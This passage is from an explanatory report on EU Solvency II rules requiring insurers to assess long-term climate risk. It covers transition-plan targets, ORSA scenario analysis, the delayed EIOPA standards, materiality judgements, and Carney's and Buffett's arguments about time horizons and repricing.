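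The targets concern the insurer's own risks, not the world's emissions. The valley insurer might aim to halve its holdings of bonds from coal-burning companies by 2032, or to cap the total value of the houses it insures on the flood plain. An insurer must consider the latest reports of the European Scientific Advisory Board on Climate Change when it sets its targets. If it also publishes a sustainability report under EU accounting law, the actions in its plan must be consistent with those in the report. A subsidiary does not need its own plan if its group's plan covers it.

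The relief that the directive lists for small insurers does not cover these plans, so a small insurer must set quantifiable targets for long-term risks that it does not have to examine in scenarios. The targets can be modest, because the plans must be proportionate to the insurer's risks.

Insurers must publish their targets every year. Article 51(1b)(e) also requires an insurer to indicate, in the part of its public annual solvency report written for market professionals, whether it has material exposure to climate risk and, where relevant, whether it has taken any action. The ORSA stays confidential, so outsiders will see the conclusion but not the scenarios behind it.

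Even this could help analysts and researchers look for unexplained differences in materiality judgements, like those EIOPA found between countries in 2024, for example by comparing two insurers that sell the same policies in the same region. The effect on insurers' candour is harder to predict. A firm may prefer to report no material exposure to avoid worrying investors, but that statement would look careless after a costly flood.

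### The standards that did not arrive

EIOPA had to send the Commission draft technical standards detailing these general duties by 29 January 2026. The standards become binding once the Commission adopts them. They were to set minimum methods for identifying and measuring sustainability risks, specify the contents of the plans, including timelines and intermediate targets, and set out how the plans relate to the ORSA and its climate scenarios.

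In December 2024 EIOPA published a draft, its *Consultation Paper on the proposal for Regulatory Technical Standards* (2024). EIOPA wanted to limit the burden on insurers by building the plans into their existing risk management and linking them to the transition plans that some firms already write. In response, Insurance Europe argued in *Solvency II* (2025) that the existing rules, strengthened in August 2022, already ensured that insurers managed sustainability risks effectively, so further requirements would add cost without clear benefit. The German insurers' association, GDV, pointed out that new requirements were arriving just as the Commission was proposing to simplify sustainability law, and blamed the time it takes for a change in political priorities to reach technical rules. The campaign group ShareAction supported the draft but urged EIOPA to take "a truly long-term view".

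Insurance Europe's argument is strongest on identifying and measuring risks, which the 2022 rules cover. It is weaker on targets, because those rules did not require insurers to set any.

The Commission then deprioritised the standards on sustainability risks. On 1 October 2025 it sent the European supervisory authorities a list of 115 powers to make detailed financial rules that it considered "non-essential". The standards were number 37, with adoption still scheduled for the second quarter of 2026 (European Commission, 2025). According to A&O Shearman's *EC letter to AMLA & ESAs on the de-prioritisation* (2025), a law firm's summary, the Commission will not adopt the listed measures before 1 October 2027. Mondaq's *Reducing the Regulatory Burden* adds that the Commission will prepare a proposal to amend or repeal the power behind any measure it has not adopted by that date.

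EIOPA therefore never published a final report. When somebody asked in August 2026 where the overdue standards were, EIOPA (2026) replied that the Commission had deprioritised them. In November 2025, EIOPA (2025) had submitted other standards, on wider economic risks, including criteria for choosing which insurers must analyse those risks in more depth in their ORSAs.

The Commission has delayed the standards on sustainability risks and may yet drop them, but as of December 2026 it has not formally done so. The duties remain, and Article 45a doesn't depend on the standards because its main requirements are specific enough to apply directly. The delay affects Article 44(2b) more. For at least the first eight months, no common EU rule will specify what a "quantifiable target" for a risk in 2050 looks like, so each national supervisor will have to decide. This is likely to widen the differences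 between countries that EIOPA has been trying to reduce since 2021.

### Capital requirements

None of these duties changes the SCR, because the lawmakers thought the ORSA was better suited to long-term climate risks, but work on the SCR continues separately.

In February 2026, EIOPA (2026) opened a consultation on whether measures such as water-resistant floors and walls reinforced against floods justify a dedicated treatment in the natural catastrophe part of the standard formula, beyond the formula's regular updates. These measures reduce claims and may help keep cover affordable in Europe, where insurance has paid for only about a quarter of past losses from extreme events. In early December, *Week 49/2026* (Insurance Europe Weekly, 2026) carried the headline "EIOPA prices climate adaptation into Solvency II". This suggests that EIOPA favours some recognition of the measures, but insurers'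 capital requirements will not change unless the Commission amends the formula.

An insurer whose customers protect their homes could then hold less capital, because it would expect smaller losses in the coming year. This would be an immediate financial incentive, which the ORSA scenarios can't provide, but it would cover only the risks that a one-year calculation can measure.

The Commission has left open stricter rules on insurers' fossil fuel assets. According to a passage on the delegated regulation, which sets out the detailed rules under the directive, in Europalov, a Norwegian register of EU law, the Commission and EIOPA will assess how insurers manage the risks of these assets. The Commission will then consider amendments, where appropriate, so that the capital and supervision rules adequately reflect those risks.

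### What a binding duty adds

An EU directive binds member states, which have to turn it into national law, but it can't by itself impose duties on a private company. Member states have until 29 January 2027 to pass these laws. *Insurance Quarterly Legal And Regulatory Update* (Waine, 2026), an Irish lawyer's summary, gives 30 January as the date they take effect. If a country is late, its insurers will have no binding duty to run the scenarios until its law is in force. Its supervisor can keep relying on the opinion in the meantime, and the Commission can take the country to court.

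Once the law applies, supervisors will no longer have to argue that "long-term" extends beyond an insurer's planning period. Supervisors who made little use of the opinion will have to apply the law, and insurers' compliance staff will have to treat a missing scenario as a breach. But insurers can also cite the law's limits. If a supervisor wants annual scenarios, or any scenarios from a small insurer, the insurer can reply that lawmakers considered this and decided against requiring them.

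Article 45a sets no penalty of its own. Supervisors examine the ORSA in their regular supervisory review and can order an insurer to correct the weaknesses they find. National law determines whether they can also impose a fine. As a last resort, Solvency II allows them to raise an insurer's SCR if deficient governance prevents it from properly identifying and managing its risks and other measures are unlikely to correct this in time.

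A capital add-on of €10 million would raise the invented insurer's SCR from €125 million to €135 million. With own funds of €200 million, its solvency ratio would fall from 160% to 148%. The insurer would also have to show the add-on separately in its public solvency report and briefly explain the supervisor's reasons. A supervisor seems very unlikely to impose an add-on for a missing climate chapter alone, though it might count the omission as one of several signs of poor governance.

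Supervisors can also act much more easily against a missing analysis than a poor one. An insurer could take two published scenarios, add a few pages on their likely effects, and probably satisfy the letter of Article 45a. A supervisor wanting something more useful would have to show that the analysis was out of proportion to the insurer's risks, and without the technical standards there is no common EU benchmark for judging that.

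## When an insurer may judge climate risk immaterial

An insurer does not have to assess long-term climate scenarios if it explains why its climate risk is immaterial. The law sets no threshold for materiality, so the conclusion depends on how the insurer interprets the word "material", which risks it considers and how far ahead it looks.

### What counts as material

Under EIOPA's test, a risk is material if ignoring it could influence the decisions or judgement of the board and other users of the ORSA. EIOPA took this test from Article 305 of the delegated regulation. Because the test concerns decisions, a risk can be material before the insurer has any money at stake. Suppose the valley insurer's board is considering selling policies in a second valley. If learning that floods there may worsen could lead the board to drop the plan, the risk is already material.

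A threshold in euros is easier to apply. An insurer might, for example, treat any potential loss below €10 million as immaterial. But a loss of €5 million a year that makes household cover permanently unprofitable would fall below that threshold, even though it could lead the board to stop selling the cover. A threshold is a reasonable aid to judgement, as long as the insurer can explain why its board would not care about smaller losses.

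Accountants define materiality similarly. Information is material to a company's accounts if omitting or misstating it could reasonably be expected to influence the investors and lenders who rely on them. Auditors often start from a percentage, such as 5% of pre-tax profit. However, accounts mainly describe the past year to outsiders, while the ORSA helps the insurer choose a strategy for the years ahead. A flood in 2050 can therefore be properly left out of the accounts and still be material in the ORSA.

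The accounting definition also contains the word "reasonably", which EIOPA's lacks. Read literally, EIOPA's test would let a board determined to ignore climate change call any climate risk immaterial, since no information would influence that board. Asking what a competent board would want to know makes more sense.

Large insurers also judge materiality for their sustainability reports, where a topic can be material because the company harms the environment, even if the company loses nothing. According to Arthur Cox's *CBI publishes insurance newsletter for June 2024* (2024), the Central Bank of Ireland, which supervises Irish insurers, sees areas of overlap between this "double materiality" and its own climate guidance. An insurer can reuse some of this work in its ORSA, but it can't simply copy the conclusion.

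### Three steps and a matrix

EIOPA's *Consultation paper on Application guidance on running climate change materiality assessment* (2021) describes a three-step procedure. EIOPA (2022) published the final guidance, which is optional, the following August after a pilot exercise with insurers and others.

The insurer first describes its products, its strategy and the period it is considering. It then lists the ways climate change could affect its products and balance sheet, whether or not the effects are large. Third, it judges how relevant each effect is, based on the size of the exposure, the effect of climate change on it and the probability of that effect. The insurer then runs scenario analysis on the material risks and explains in writing why it judged the others immaterial.

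EIOPA demonstrates the steps on an invented property insurer, an average of real insurers with high exposure to natural catastrophes. The insurer's investments are mostly corporate bonds, and it wants to sell more catastrophe cover. EIOPA concludes that the bonds could lose value if the companies that issued them adapt badly to a low-carbon economy or suffer floods. It expects slow changes, such as rising average temperatures, to have little effect on the investments. After these initial qualitative judgements, EIOPA does calculations, for which it also provides data on the exposure of 1.5 million European firms to physical hazards.

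The insurer can record its judgements in a materiality matrix, which sets impact against probability separately for each time horizon. The valley insurer's matrix might look like this, with impact first and probability second.

| Risk | 1–5 years | 5–10 years | More than 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floods in the valley | High, low | High, medium | High, high |
| Carbon tax weakens the coal-burning company | Medium, low | Medium, medium | Low impact, because the bonds have matured |
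| Reinsurance becomes scarce | Medium, low | Medium, medium | High, unknown |

With the matrix, an insurer cannot treat a risk as immaterial just because it is small today. The valley floods, for instance, become much more likely at the longer horizons. EIOPA borrowed the example containing this table from the British supervisor, and the table's horizons are far shorter than those in EIOPA's own 2021 opinion, where the long term is 80 years. An insurer that reports "no material risk in the long term" could mean 2040 or 2100, so a supervisor has to ask which.

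The probability column creates a more serious problem because, before any scenario analysis, the insurer has to estimate the probabilities that scenario analysis is meant to do without. An insurer that rates a sudden carbon tax as improbable and drops it has excluded the kind of future that scenarios are meant to explore. It would be safer to treat a high-impact risk as material when its probability is unknown.

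EIOPA received 22 responses to its consultation. Its *Feedback Statement on comments received on the consultation paper* (2022) reports that some respondents feared insurers would treat the guidance as binding and apply it without considering their own risks. EIOPA agreed that a variety of approaches was important and encouraged each insurer to choose the one that suited its business. This keeps the ORSA the insurer's own assessment, but makes insurers' conclusions harder to compare.

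### Why insurers say the risk is immaterial

When EIOPA reviewed ORSAs from 2019, some insurers had explained that climate risk was immaterial because of their business model or their reinsurance.

An insurer's business model can sometimes justify judging climate risk immaterial. An insurer that has stopped selling policies, expects to pay its last claim in 2031 and invests in short-dated bonds will have closed before most of the damage occurs. A firm that covers only legal expenses may also have little exposure. But insurers can reach this conclusion too quickly because they tend to think of floods and storms. EIOPA's lists of examples also include hail damage to cars, a collapse in travel insurance after a pandemic made more likely by climate change, and lower demand for occupational pensions from carbon-intensive companies. The judgement also has to reflect the business model the insurer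 plans to have, so EIOPA's invented insurer, which wants to expand its catastrophe cover, couldn't rely on its present portfolio.

Reinsurance reduces losses considerably, so insurers may be tempted to use it to argue that climate risk is immaterial. Suppose the valley insurer has own funds of €200 million and an SCR of €125 million, and a flood causes €60 million of claims. The insurer keeps the first €10 million and its reinsurer pays the rest. The solvency ratio falls from 160% to 152%, and the board may well conclude that floods are not a major concern.

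That conclusion depends on a reinsurance contract that insurers typically renew every year. After two bad floods, the reinsurer might cover only losses above €25 million, and the same flood would then reduce the ratio to 140%. With no reinsurance, the ratio would fall to 112%, or lower still because the SCR rises when an insurer loses its cover. EIOPA warns insurers against concluding prematurely that physical risk is immaterial just because reinsurance currently covers it. It also expects that reinsurance could become too expensive for smaller insurers in some markets.

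Early loss estimates can also be too low. After the floods of July 2021, BaFin, the German supervisor, surveyed 176 insurers and reinsurers and found that losses from the event had risen further. An insurer that has bought cover up to a fixed sum must bear any losses above that limit.

An insurer can still make the reinsurance argument if it tests it. For example, an insurer that collects €300 million in premiums and pays €4 million for flood reinsurance could cover a tripling of that cost by raising its own prices by less than 3%. It would also need some reason to think that reinsurers will keep offering cover. A sound approach is to assess the loss before reinsurance, then estimate how much of that cover would still be available in a worse climate. EIOPA left reinsurance out of most of its worked examples for simplicity, although it told insurers to consider it where relevant.

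### Three hard cases

Suppose a property insurer covers 1,000 houses in a valley that official flood maps still show as safe, and has never paid a flood claim there. It cannot estimate future losses by multiplying present losses by the expected growth in damage, because present losses are zero. It has to start from the location of the houses and a projection of future floods. If a flood would cause €30,000 of damage per house, the total is €30 million. With a 1% chance of such a flood each year by 2050, the average annual cost is only €300,000, which looks immaterial, but a single flood would consume 15% of the insurer's own funds of €200 million.

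This insurer should probably judge the risk material. It could argue that it renews its policies every year and could leave the valley in time, but when to leave is a strategic decision, and the board can't make it well if it ignores the risk.

A life insurer that holds only government bonds is harder to judge. It insures no houses and has no investments in carbon-intensive companies, but investors may demand higher interest from countries that are vulnerable to extreme weather or depend on oil, gas or coal. If the insurer holds €1,000 million of bonds that lose about 12% of their value for each percentage point of extra interest, it would lose about €60 million from a rise of half a point. Its liabilities would not fall by the same amount, because insurers discount them at risk-free rates, though adjustments in Solvency II can offset part of the loss.

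An insurer could justify judging the climate risk of its government bonds immaterial if they came from many countries and matured within a few years. It could not do so for a portfolio of 30-year bonds from one drought-prone country, even though it would be difficult to say how much of any loss was due to climate change and how much to the country's debts.

The insurer also has to consider risks to the people it covers. *EU's Insurance Watchdog Warns of Risks Tied to Extreme Heat* (Schwartzkopff, 2026) quotes EIOPA's chair, Petra Hielkema, as saying that the effect of heatwaves on health "could become a material risk factor for certain insurance lines", despite offsetting factors and diversification. She described the study behind this as preliminary. A firm that sells both life cover and annuities has some natural protection against higher mortality. Medical and income protection cover,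 which EIOPA named among the lines likely to be affected, lack that offset. A risk can therefore be material for one line of business without being material for the whole firm.

The third case is a small mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, that covers farms in one region. More hail and floods would increase its crop claims, and heat would reduce harvests. If farming became impossible in parts of the region, the insurer would also lose its customers there. It can't offset these losses with business elsewhere, and because it is a mutual, it can't sell shares to raise capital. Its climate risk is clearly material, and the reinsurance argument is especially weak for a firm this small.

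But if the mutual qualifies as a small and non-complex undertaking, it won't have to run scenarios, whatever it concludes about materiality. EIOPA noted in its cost analysis that scenario analysis can be less complex for small insurers concentrated in a few local markets. The mutual might need only projections of local weather, crops and reinsurance prices, far fewer than a multinational group would need.

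### Equal exposures, opposite answers

Two insurers with the same exposure can reach different conclusions about materiality without miscalculating, because the law does not set a percentage threshold. Suppose each has own funds of €200 million and would lose €15 million in the same flood in 2050. The first treats losses below 10% of own funds (€20 million) as immaterial, so it writes a short explanation. The second uses 5% (€10 million), so it has to run at least two scenarios.

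Similar differences arise if one insurer counts losses before reinsurance and the other after it, or if one stops at 2035. The level of detail matters too. EIOPA suggests that insurers may want to break their matrix down, for example into flood risk in a single country. This gives the board more information but makes each entry smaller. If the first insurer listed floods at €15 million, storms at €12 million, hail at €8 million and losses on bonds at €10 million, each would fall below its threshold, although together they come to €45 million, or 22.5% of own funds. They would be unlikely to occur in the same year, but the insurer could face all of them over 20 years.

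EIOPA found that conclusions about materiality differed among countries with comparable exposures, and suspected that insurers were using different thresholds. A supervisor could resolve much of this by asking each insurer to state its threshold, whether it applies before or after reinsurance, and why a loss just below it would not affect a decision. The supervisor could also ask for the total of the risks that the insurer has dismissed individually.

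### Judging a risk before analysing it

Critics can fairly call the procedure circular. An insurer runs scenarios to find out how much climate change could hurt it, but it only has to run them if it has already judged that the harm could be material. The firms that understand the risk least are the most likely to miss it, and an insurer that wrongly judges the risk immaterial skips the analysis that would have corrected the mistake.

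The usual defence of the materiality test is that it keeps the work proportionate. A legal expenses insurer has limited staff, and flood scenarios would take time away from work on cyberattacks or fraud. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), which sets global standards, received a similar comment. Its *Resolution of consultation comments on Climate Risk Package 3 supporting material* (2025) records the commenter's argument that insurers' capacity is limited and that too narrow a focus on climate change could make them more vulnerable to other risks. IAIS answered that the paper under consultation was about climate-related risks.

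A materiality assessment also needs less information than a full scenario analysis. An insurer can look up which of the houses it insures a projected flood would reach without calculating its balance sheet in 2060. The assessment is like a medical screening test, which doctors use to decide who needs a more expensive test. A screening test has to err towards false alarms, because a patient it wrongly clears gets no second test. An insurer that wrongly finds climate risk material wastes some money on scenarios and will probably learn that it is safer than it thought. If it wrongly finds the risk immaterial, the error can last until the losses arrive, unless the insurer corrects it in a later ORSA or the supervisor notices it.

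The circularity is a problem mainly for risks that a simple check can't detect. Location data work well for assessing flood risk, but not for judging whether reinsurers will withdraw, customers will leave or a government's bonds will fall in value. To assess these indirect effects, an insurer has to think through a sequence of events, which is already a small scenario analysis. The best remedy is probably to require a rough version of this analysis before the insurer judges whether climate risk is material, with a page or two on what the firm would look like in a world 3°C warmer.

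### What supervisors found and did

Ireland has the most detailed public record. In a review of 39 insurers' ORSAs, the Central Bank of Ireland told insurers to consider secondary impacts and their materiality, according to Mondaq's *Central Bank updates (re)insurers on key regulatory developments*. Its March 2023 climate guidance made a materiality assessment the first step. Six months later, it reported that few firms were carrying out the broad assessment it had asked for, according to A&L Goodbody's *Combatting climate risk*.

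In 2024 the Central Bank examined the materiality assessments of 29 insurers and reinsurers. Arthur Cox's *CBI Insurance Newsletter September 2024* (2024) reports that most had made efforts to follow the guidance, and that the Central Bank accepted there was no single right method. But the Central Bank wanted insurers to start from a clearly explained baseline scenario, consider every risk category and time horizon, and reach clear conclusions. It also encouraged them to do more to test whether those conclusions were reasonable, according to William Fry's *Central Bank Publishes Latest Insurance Newsletter* (2024). The request for a baseline scenario partly answers the circularity objection, because an insurer has to describe some future before it can dismiss the risk.

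The Central Bank was still asking for some of this in December 2025. Mondaq's *Central Bank of Ireland publishes final insurance newsletter for 2025* lists an expectation that insurers state explicit conclusions on both physical and transition risk for the short, medium and long term. The analysis of second-order and indirect effects remained weak. William Fry's *Central Bank Publishes First Insurance Newsletter of 2026* (2026) notes that the Central Bank reported in March 2026 on another thematic review, of how insurers integrate climate risk. Repeated reviews seem to have improved the Irish assessments slowly, and least where the circularity problem is worst.

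The German evidence is about climate analysis in general. BaFin's *Fine-tuning climate scenarios* (2023) reports that only 25% of insurers used climate stress tests and scenario analyses at the end of 2021. *Considerable room for improvement* (Auert-Bohlander, Buck and Wienstroer, August 2025) describes a BaFin study of the financial sector, which found that many companies were addressing physical climate risks but were still far from fully integrating them into their risk management.

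EIOPA's 2025 statement does not report how many insurers had found climate risk immaterial or how often supervisors had rejected such a finding. Without these figures, nobody outside the supervisory authorities can tell whether the materiality test mostly exempts insurers with little exposure or mostly lets exposed insurers avoid scenario analysis.

### Other ways to decide

Supervisors could instead presume that climate risk is material and require every insurer to run scenarios unless it proved it had no need to. EIOPA's requirement to explain a finding of immateriality is already a weak form of this. A stronger presumption would solve most of the circularity problem, since an insurer that was unsure would do the analysis. But some firms would have to pay for scenarios from which they learn nothing, or for consultants to prove that a clearly immaterial risk is immaterial. The presumption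 would be easier to justify for insurers that sell property cover or hold large amounts of long-dated bonds than for the whole market.

A common threshold set by the supervisor would make the two insurers in the earlier example reach the same answer. But if the threshold were a loss, such as 5% of own funds, the supervisor would also have to specify the flood, the year, the warming and the treatment of reinsurance. It would then be designing a scenario just to decide which insurers must run scenarios. A threshold based on exposure would be simpler. An insurer might have to run scenarios if, for example, more than a tenth of the buildings it covers are in places where floods are likely at 3°C of warming. This threshold would still miss the indirect effects, and some insurers would manage their portfolios to stay just below it.

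Supervisors need no new rule to compare similar insurers and question those that reach unusual conclusions. PwC's *Aktuelle CSRD-Berichterstattung*, a German analysis of sustainability reports, found that 23 of 24 insurers rated transition risk as material, all 23 in their investments and 12 also in their insurance business. A large insurer with an ordinary investment portfolio that called transition risk immaterial in its ORSA would therefore need to explain why, even though ORSAs and sustainability reports do not use exactly the same materiality test.

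Peer comparison is weak because a whole market can be wrong. In 2019, when few ORSAs referred to climate scenarios, an insurer without one would have looked normal. Supervisors could reduce this danger by presuming that climate risk is material for the most exposed types of insurer and using peer comparison for the rest. The presumption would not apply to the legal expenses insurer, but the insurer in the valley that isn't yet on the flood maps would have to show that its risk is immaterial.

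## Long horizons and short planning periods

Whether an insurer judges a risk to be material depends on how far ahead it looks, and most insurers plan only three to five years ahead. In 2015 Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, the international body that monitors the financial system, gave a reason why this might not be enough.

### The tragedy of the horizon

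In *Breaking the tragedy of the horizon*, a speech to insurers at Lloyd's of London, Carney (2015) compared climate change to the tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a resource because nobody owns it. He argued that with climate change, the obstacle was time.

The worst damage from climate change will come after the planning periods of the people who make decisions. Carney listed these periods as the business cycle, the political cycle and the horizon of authorities such as central banks, which can act only within their mandates. That horizon is about two years for monetary policy and about a decade for financial stability policy. Credit ratings typically cover only three years.

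The cost of damage from climate change falls on future generations, so the present generation, which could prevent the damage, has "no direct incentive to fix" the problem.

The last premise is that cheap remedies will be gone by the time the damage is obvious. Warming depends on the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, so each year of delay makes the remaining cuts steeper and more expensive. Carney (2019) argues in *A New Horizon* that once climate change is a clear danger to financial stability, it could already be too late to limit warming to 2°C.

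A firm or authority that waits for the risk to appear in its own figures will therefore act too late. Carney rejected changing capital rules to speed up the transition. He wanted companies to publish their emissions and plans, and governments to indicate a range for future carbon prices. He also suggested that stress tests could work as a "time machine" for risks years ahead, which is close to what EIOPA later asked insurers to do in the ORSA.

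However, Carney's argument is mainly about global emissions. One insurer's foresight hardly affects global warming, so the last premise does not by itself give an insurer a reason to study conditions in 2060. The insurer needs a reason of its own, such as the risk of regretting a commitment or losing a market.

### Can the future reach today's decisions?

Financial theory gives a reason to doubt that short planning periods lead managers to ignore distant losses. The price of a share should equal the present value of all the income investors expect from it, however distant. An investor who plans to sell in 2030 still has to care about the share's income in 2060, because the next buyer will. If markets worked this way, an expected loss in 2060 would lower the share price now, and a manager with a three-year plan would notice.

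This works only if investors can estimate the distant loss and the loss falls on the company. A coal company's emissions mostly harm other people, so they lower its share price only if investors expect a tax, a lawsuit or falling demand. *ECB Official Warns of 'Chronic' Climate Risk as Weather Shocks Mount* (Schwartzkopff, 2026) reports the view of Louise Kooy-Henckel, who heads sustainable investment solutions at the asset manager BlackRock, that markets do not price chronic climate risks. This is an informed opinion, not a measurement. EIOPA's 2019 comparison of sustainable companies' shares with others found no meaningful difference, which could mean either that investors ignored the risk or that the risk was small in the years EIOPA studied.

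A more direct test would compare the yields on two bonds from the same company, one maturing in 5 years and the other in 30. If investors look decades ahead, the extra yield on the longer bond should be larger for companies exposed to climate damage than for similar companies that are not.

Life insurers also complicate the premise about planning periods. Carney himself noted that British insurers managed almost £2 trillion of assets to match liabilities that often span decades. A firm that sells an annuity to a 60-year-old today may still be paying it in 2060, and it already projects those payments when it calculates its technical provisions. But its board may set strategy for only a few years at a time.

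Climate losses can also come soon, as when a government announces a carbon tax. Between 2022 and 2024, the French supervisor, ACPR, tested insurers against both near and distant losses. According to ACPR's *Main results of the climate exercise for the insurance sector*, 15 insurance groups that together hold 90% of the French market took part. ACPR supplied the scenarios and main assumptions, and the insurers calculated the effects on their own balance sheets.

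In ACPR (2024), results were much worse in the short-term scenario than in the long-term one. In the short-term scenario, natural disaster claims rose by 141% and assets lost 13% of their value in 2025, and by 2027 the market's solvency ratio was 60 percentage points below the reference scenario. In the long-term scenario, a disorderly transition left assets in 2050 only 3.5% below the reference. The supervisor chose how severe to make each scenario, so the gap doesn't prove that distant losses are smaller. But it does mean that an insurer could come away from a long-term exercise reassured about its investments.

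Carney had allowed for near-term shocks. He listed transition risk as a threat to financial stability, and warned that if investors suddenly took the distant future into account, the resulting fall in prices could destabilise markets. The horizon argument is therefore stronger for physical damage and long-term strategy than for transition risk.

Authorities with short horizons can also act early. According to Schwartzkopff, the European Central Bank began in June 2026 to reduce the value it gives to some bonds that banks pledge as collateral for its loans, by up to 5%, to account for climate transition risk. A bank that pledges €100 million of such bonds could therefore lose up to €5 million of borrowing capacity. The central bank did this to protect its own balance sheet, so it could address a distant risk under its existing mandate.

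### Yearly repricing

Property insurers have a simpler reply to Carney: they can raise their prices every year. Warren Buffett, whose company Berkshire Hathaway owns large insurers, made the best-known version of this argument in his annual letter to shareholders (Carrier Management, 2016). Berkshire had received a shareholder proposal to report on the dangers of climate change to its insurance business, similar to what European supervisors now request.

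Buffett thought climate change was probably a major problem for the planet. He wrote that insurers would have reason to worry if they sold 10- or 20-year policies at fixed prices, but that with yearly policies, higher risks quickly lead to higher premiums. On this view, growing losses make an insurer more valuable. His example was the car insurer GEICO, whose average loss per policy rose from about $30 a year in 1951 to about $1,000 in 2015, and whose premiums rose too. If costs had stayed the same, he wrote, GEICO would have had $600 million of business a year instead of $23 billion.

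European insurers reasoned similarly in the ORSAs that supervisors reviewed before the 2021 opinion, and often cited rising premiums as protection against physical risk. Carney agreed that short policies left general insurers well placed in the near term. Recent prices also support the argument. Carrier Management (2025) quoted Buffett as saying that insurance prices rose in 2024, reflecting much greater damage from severe thunderstorms. Buffett added that climate change "may have been announcing its arrival", and that a truly staggering loss would come some day, possibly more than once in a year.

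Repricing protects an insurer only if it can see the trend. GEICO could follow repair costs through a steady stream of claims, but floods are rare and irregular, so an insurer has to average many years of claims to estimate the risk. If flood claims grow by 2% a year and the insurer bases next year's premium on its average claims over the past ten years, it will underestimate next year's claims by about 10%. An insurer that expects to pay €70 of every €100 of premium in claims will then pay about €78. With expenses of €25, a planned profit of €5 becomes a loss of €3, and the loss recurs every year despite annual repricing. Carney cited an estimate that insurers' models could understate losses by as much as 50% if recent weather became normal.

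Customers also have to be willing and able to pay. ACPR (2024) reported that in the French exercise, premiums for natural disaster cover rose by 158% between 2022 and 2050 in the adverse scenario, while claims rose by 105%. Even in the baseline scenario, premiums rose by 127%. The 158% increase is about 3.4% a year, slower than the 5.6% a year at which GEICO's losses grew. If the French figure includes general inflation, Buffett's argument still holds on average. If it excludes inflation, premiums will probably grow faster than most households' incomes.

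The argument is weakest in the worst-hit areas, which don't show up in the averages. In the worst-hit French departments, claims could rise two- to five-fold, and participating insurers estimated that they would need to raise premiums by 130–200% over 30 years. If claims initially took €60 of every €100 in premiums, a five-fold increase would bring them to €300. A 200% rise would bring premiums to the same €300, leaving nothing for expenses. In an earlier French pilot exercise, projected claims rose five- to six-fold in some departments between 2020 and 2050, mainly because of drought and flooding, and ACPR concluded that some areas might become uninsurable. According to Asia Insurance Post, the French environment minister, Agnès Pannier-Runacher, has also said that climate change could leave some citizens unable to get insurance.

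An insurer can't reprice its policies in a market that has disappeared. Carney described extreme cases in the Caribbean in which households could no longer get private cover, mortgage lending dried up, house prices collapsed and people abandoned whole neighbourhoods. In Britain, the state backed Flood Re, a scheme to keep flood insurance affordable for half a million homes. Buffett's argument fits Berkshire, which can lose its business on one coast and grow elsewhere, much better than it fits the small farm mutual.

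Yearly repricing does not cover two other parts of the business, liability insurance and investments. A liability insurer may receive claims decades after it collected the premium. Asbestos claims were expected to cost insurers in the United States $85 billion, on policies they could no longer reprice. When Carney spoke, courts had mostly rejected climate lawsuits and he thought it was too early to compare them closely with asbestos, but a policy that covers a company's directors in 2026 could have a similar problem. On the investment side, an insurer may have good reason to withdraw flood cover from a town, but doing so may lower the value of the buildings it owns there.

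Buffett told Berkshire's shareholders that climate change should not be on their list of worries, but that a homeowner in a low-lying area might consider moving. His advice is closer to Carney's view than it first appears, because it illustrates Carney's premise that those best able to act will not bear the cost. An insurer can stop covering the area within a year, while the homeowner has to sell the house to leave.

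### Three versions of the long term

Official documents give different lengths for the long term. The shorter horizons in the materiality matrix come from EIOPA's *Consultation paper on application guidance* (2021), which appeared eight months after the opinion.

| | Short term | Medium term | Long term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual ORSA practice | No separate periods: 3–5 years in total | | |
| EIOPA's 2021 opinion | 5–10 years | 30 years | 80 years |
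| EIOPA's draft guidance, 2021 | 1–5 years | 5–10 years | 10 years or more |

The year 2035 counts as short term under the opinion and medium term under the guidance. The periods differ because EIOPA took those in the opinion from its work on natural catastrophe risk, where they follow the periods for which climate scientists make projections, and based those in the guidance on business decisions. Boards typically set strategy and risk appetite for one to five years, and a new product has to remain viable for five to ten.

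The guidance is more useful for deciding who in the firm should read the analysis, and the opinion for deciding which climate data to use. Insurers need both, but they shouldn't use the same names for both. Years such as "2035" or "2060" would be clearer in the ORSA than "medium term" or "long term".

The insurance industry has raised the same issue. AMICE (2021), which represents mutual insurers, wanted each insurer to choose its own time horizon. AAE (2025), the European actuarial association, asked for consistent time horizons across the EU's various sustainability rules. The two requests conflict, because horizons that insurers choose for themselves will not be consistent with each other.

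### What a loss in 2060 weighs today

Even a board that believes a distant loss will happen may give it little weight because of discounting, which converts a future sum into today's money. If the yearly discount rate is *r*, a loss *L* in *n* years has a present value of *L* ÷ (1 + *r*)ⁿ. For a loss in 2060, *n* is 34.

Suppose the invented insurer, with own funds of €200 million, will certainly lose €100 million in 2060. The table compares a discount rate of 2%, which suits a very safe promise, with one of 8%, which is closer to the return shareholders might want. The second row replaces the single loss with a permanent one, such as the profit lost when the insurer can no longer sell policies in a region.

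| | Value today at 2% | Value today at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million, once, in 2060 | €51 million | €7.3 million |
| €10 million every year from 2060 | €260 million | €9.9 million |

If the insurer treats losses below 5% of own funds (€10 million) as immaterial, both losses are immaterial at a discount rate of 8%. At 2%, the single loss equals a quarter of own funds and the permanent loss exceeds them.

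A board may have a sound reason to use 8%. If it can earn 8% a year, €10 million invested today will grow to about €137 million by 2060, more than enough to pay for the single loss. But this assumes that the firm keeps the money and that its investments do well in the same scenario in which the loss occurs. Policyholders' interests also differ from shareholders', because policyholders suffer if own funds run out. The supervisor's job is to protect policyholders, and a rate based on the return shareholders want is a poor measure of policyholders' losses.

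Discounting makes distant losses look small. A long-term scenario partly avoids this problem because it gives the insurer's position in 2060, for instance a solvency ratio of 90%, without discounting it to today's money. The board still needs a discount rate to decide how much to spend now to prevent the loss.

### Does a long scenario change a decision now?

In reply to EIOPA's draft guidance, some insurers objected that quantitative scenarios over decades did not match business plans of three to five years. They feared that the results would be of little use for management decisions and would not be reflected in action plans, which have short-term objectives. EIOPA accepted that reconciling the two time frames was the challenge and answered that "a new approach in the ORSA might be needed", but did not describe one.

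A distant loss should change a decision today only if waiting makes the loss harder or more expensive to avoid. If the valley insurer can stop selling flood cover in 2045 as easily as in 2027, its board can reasonably note the risk and carry on. The scenario becomes useful when the insurer is about to make a commitment that outlasts its planning period, such as lending a coastal hotel money for 30 years, buying an office building on the flood plain, or guaranteeing the price of a health policy for life. Some protective steps also take many years. An insurer that wants half its customers to live outside the valley by 2045 probably has to start well before 2040.

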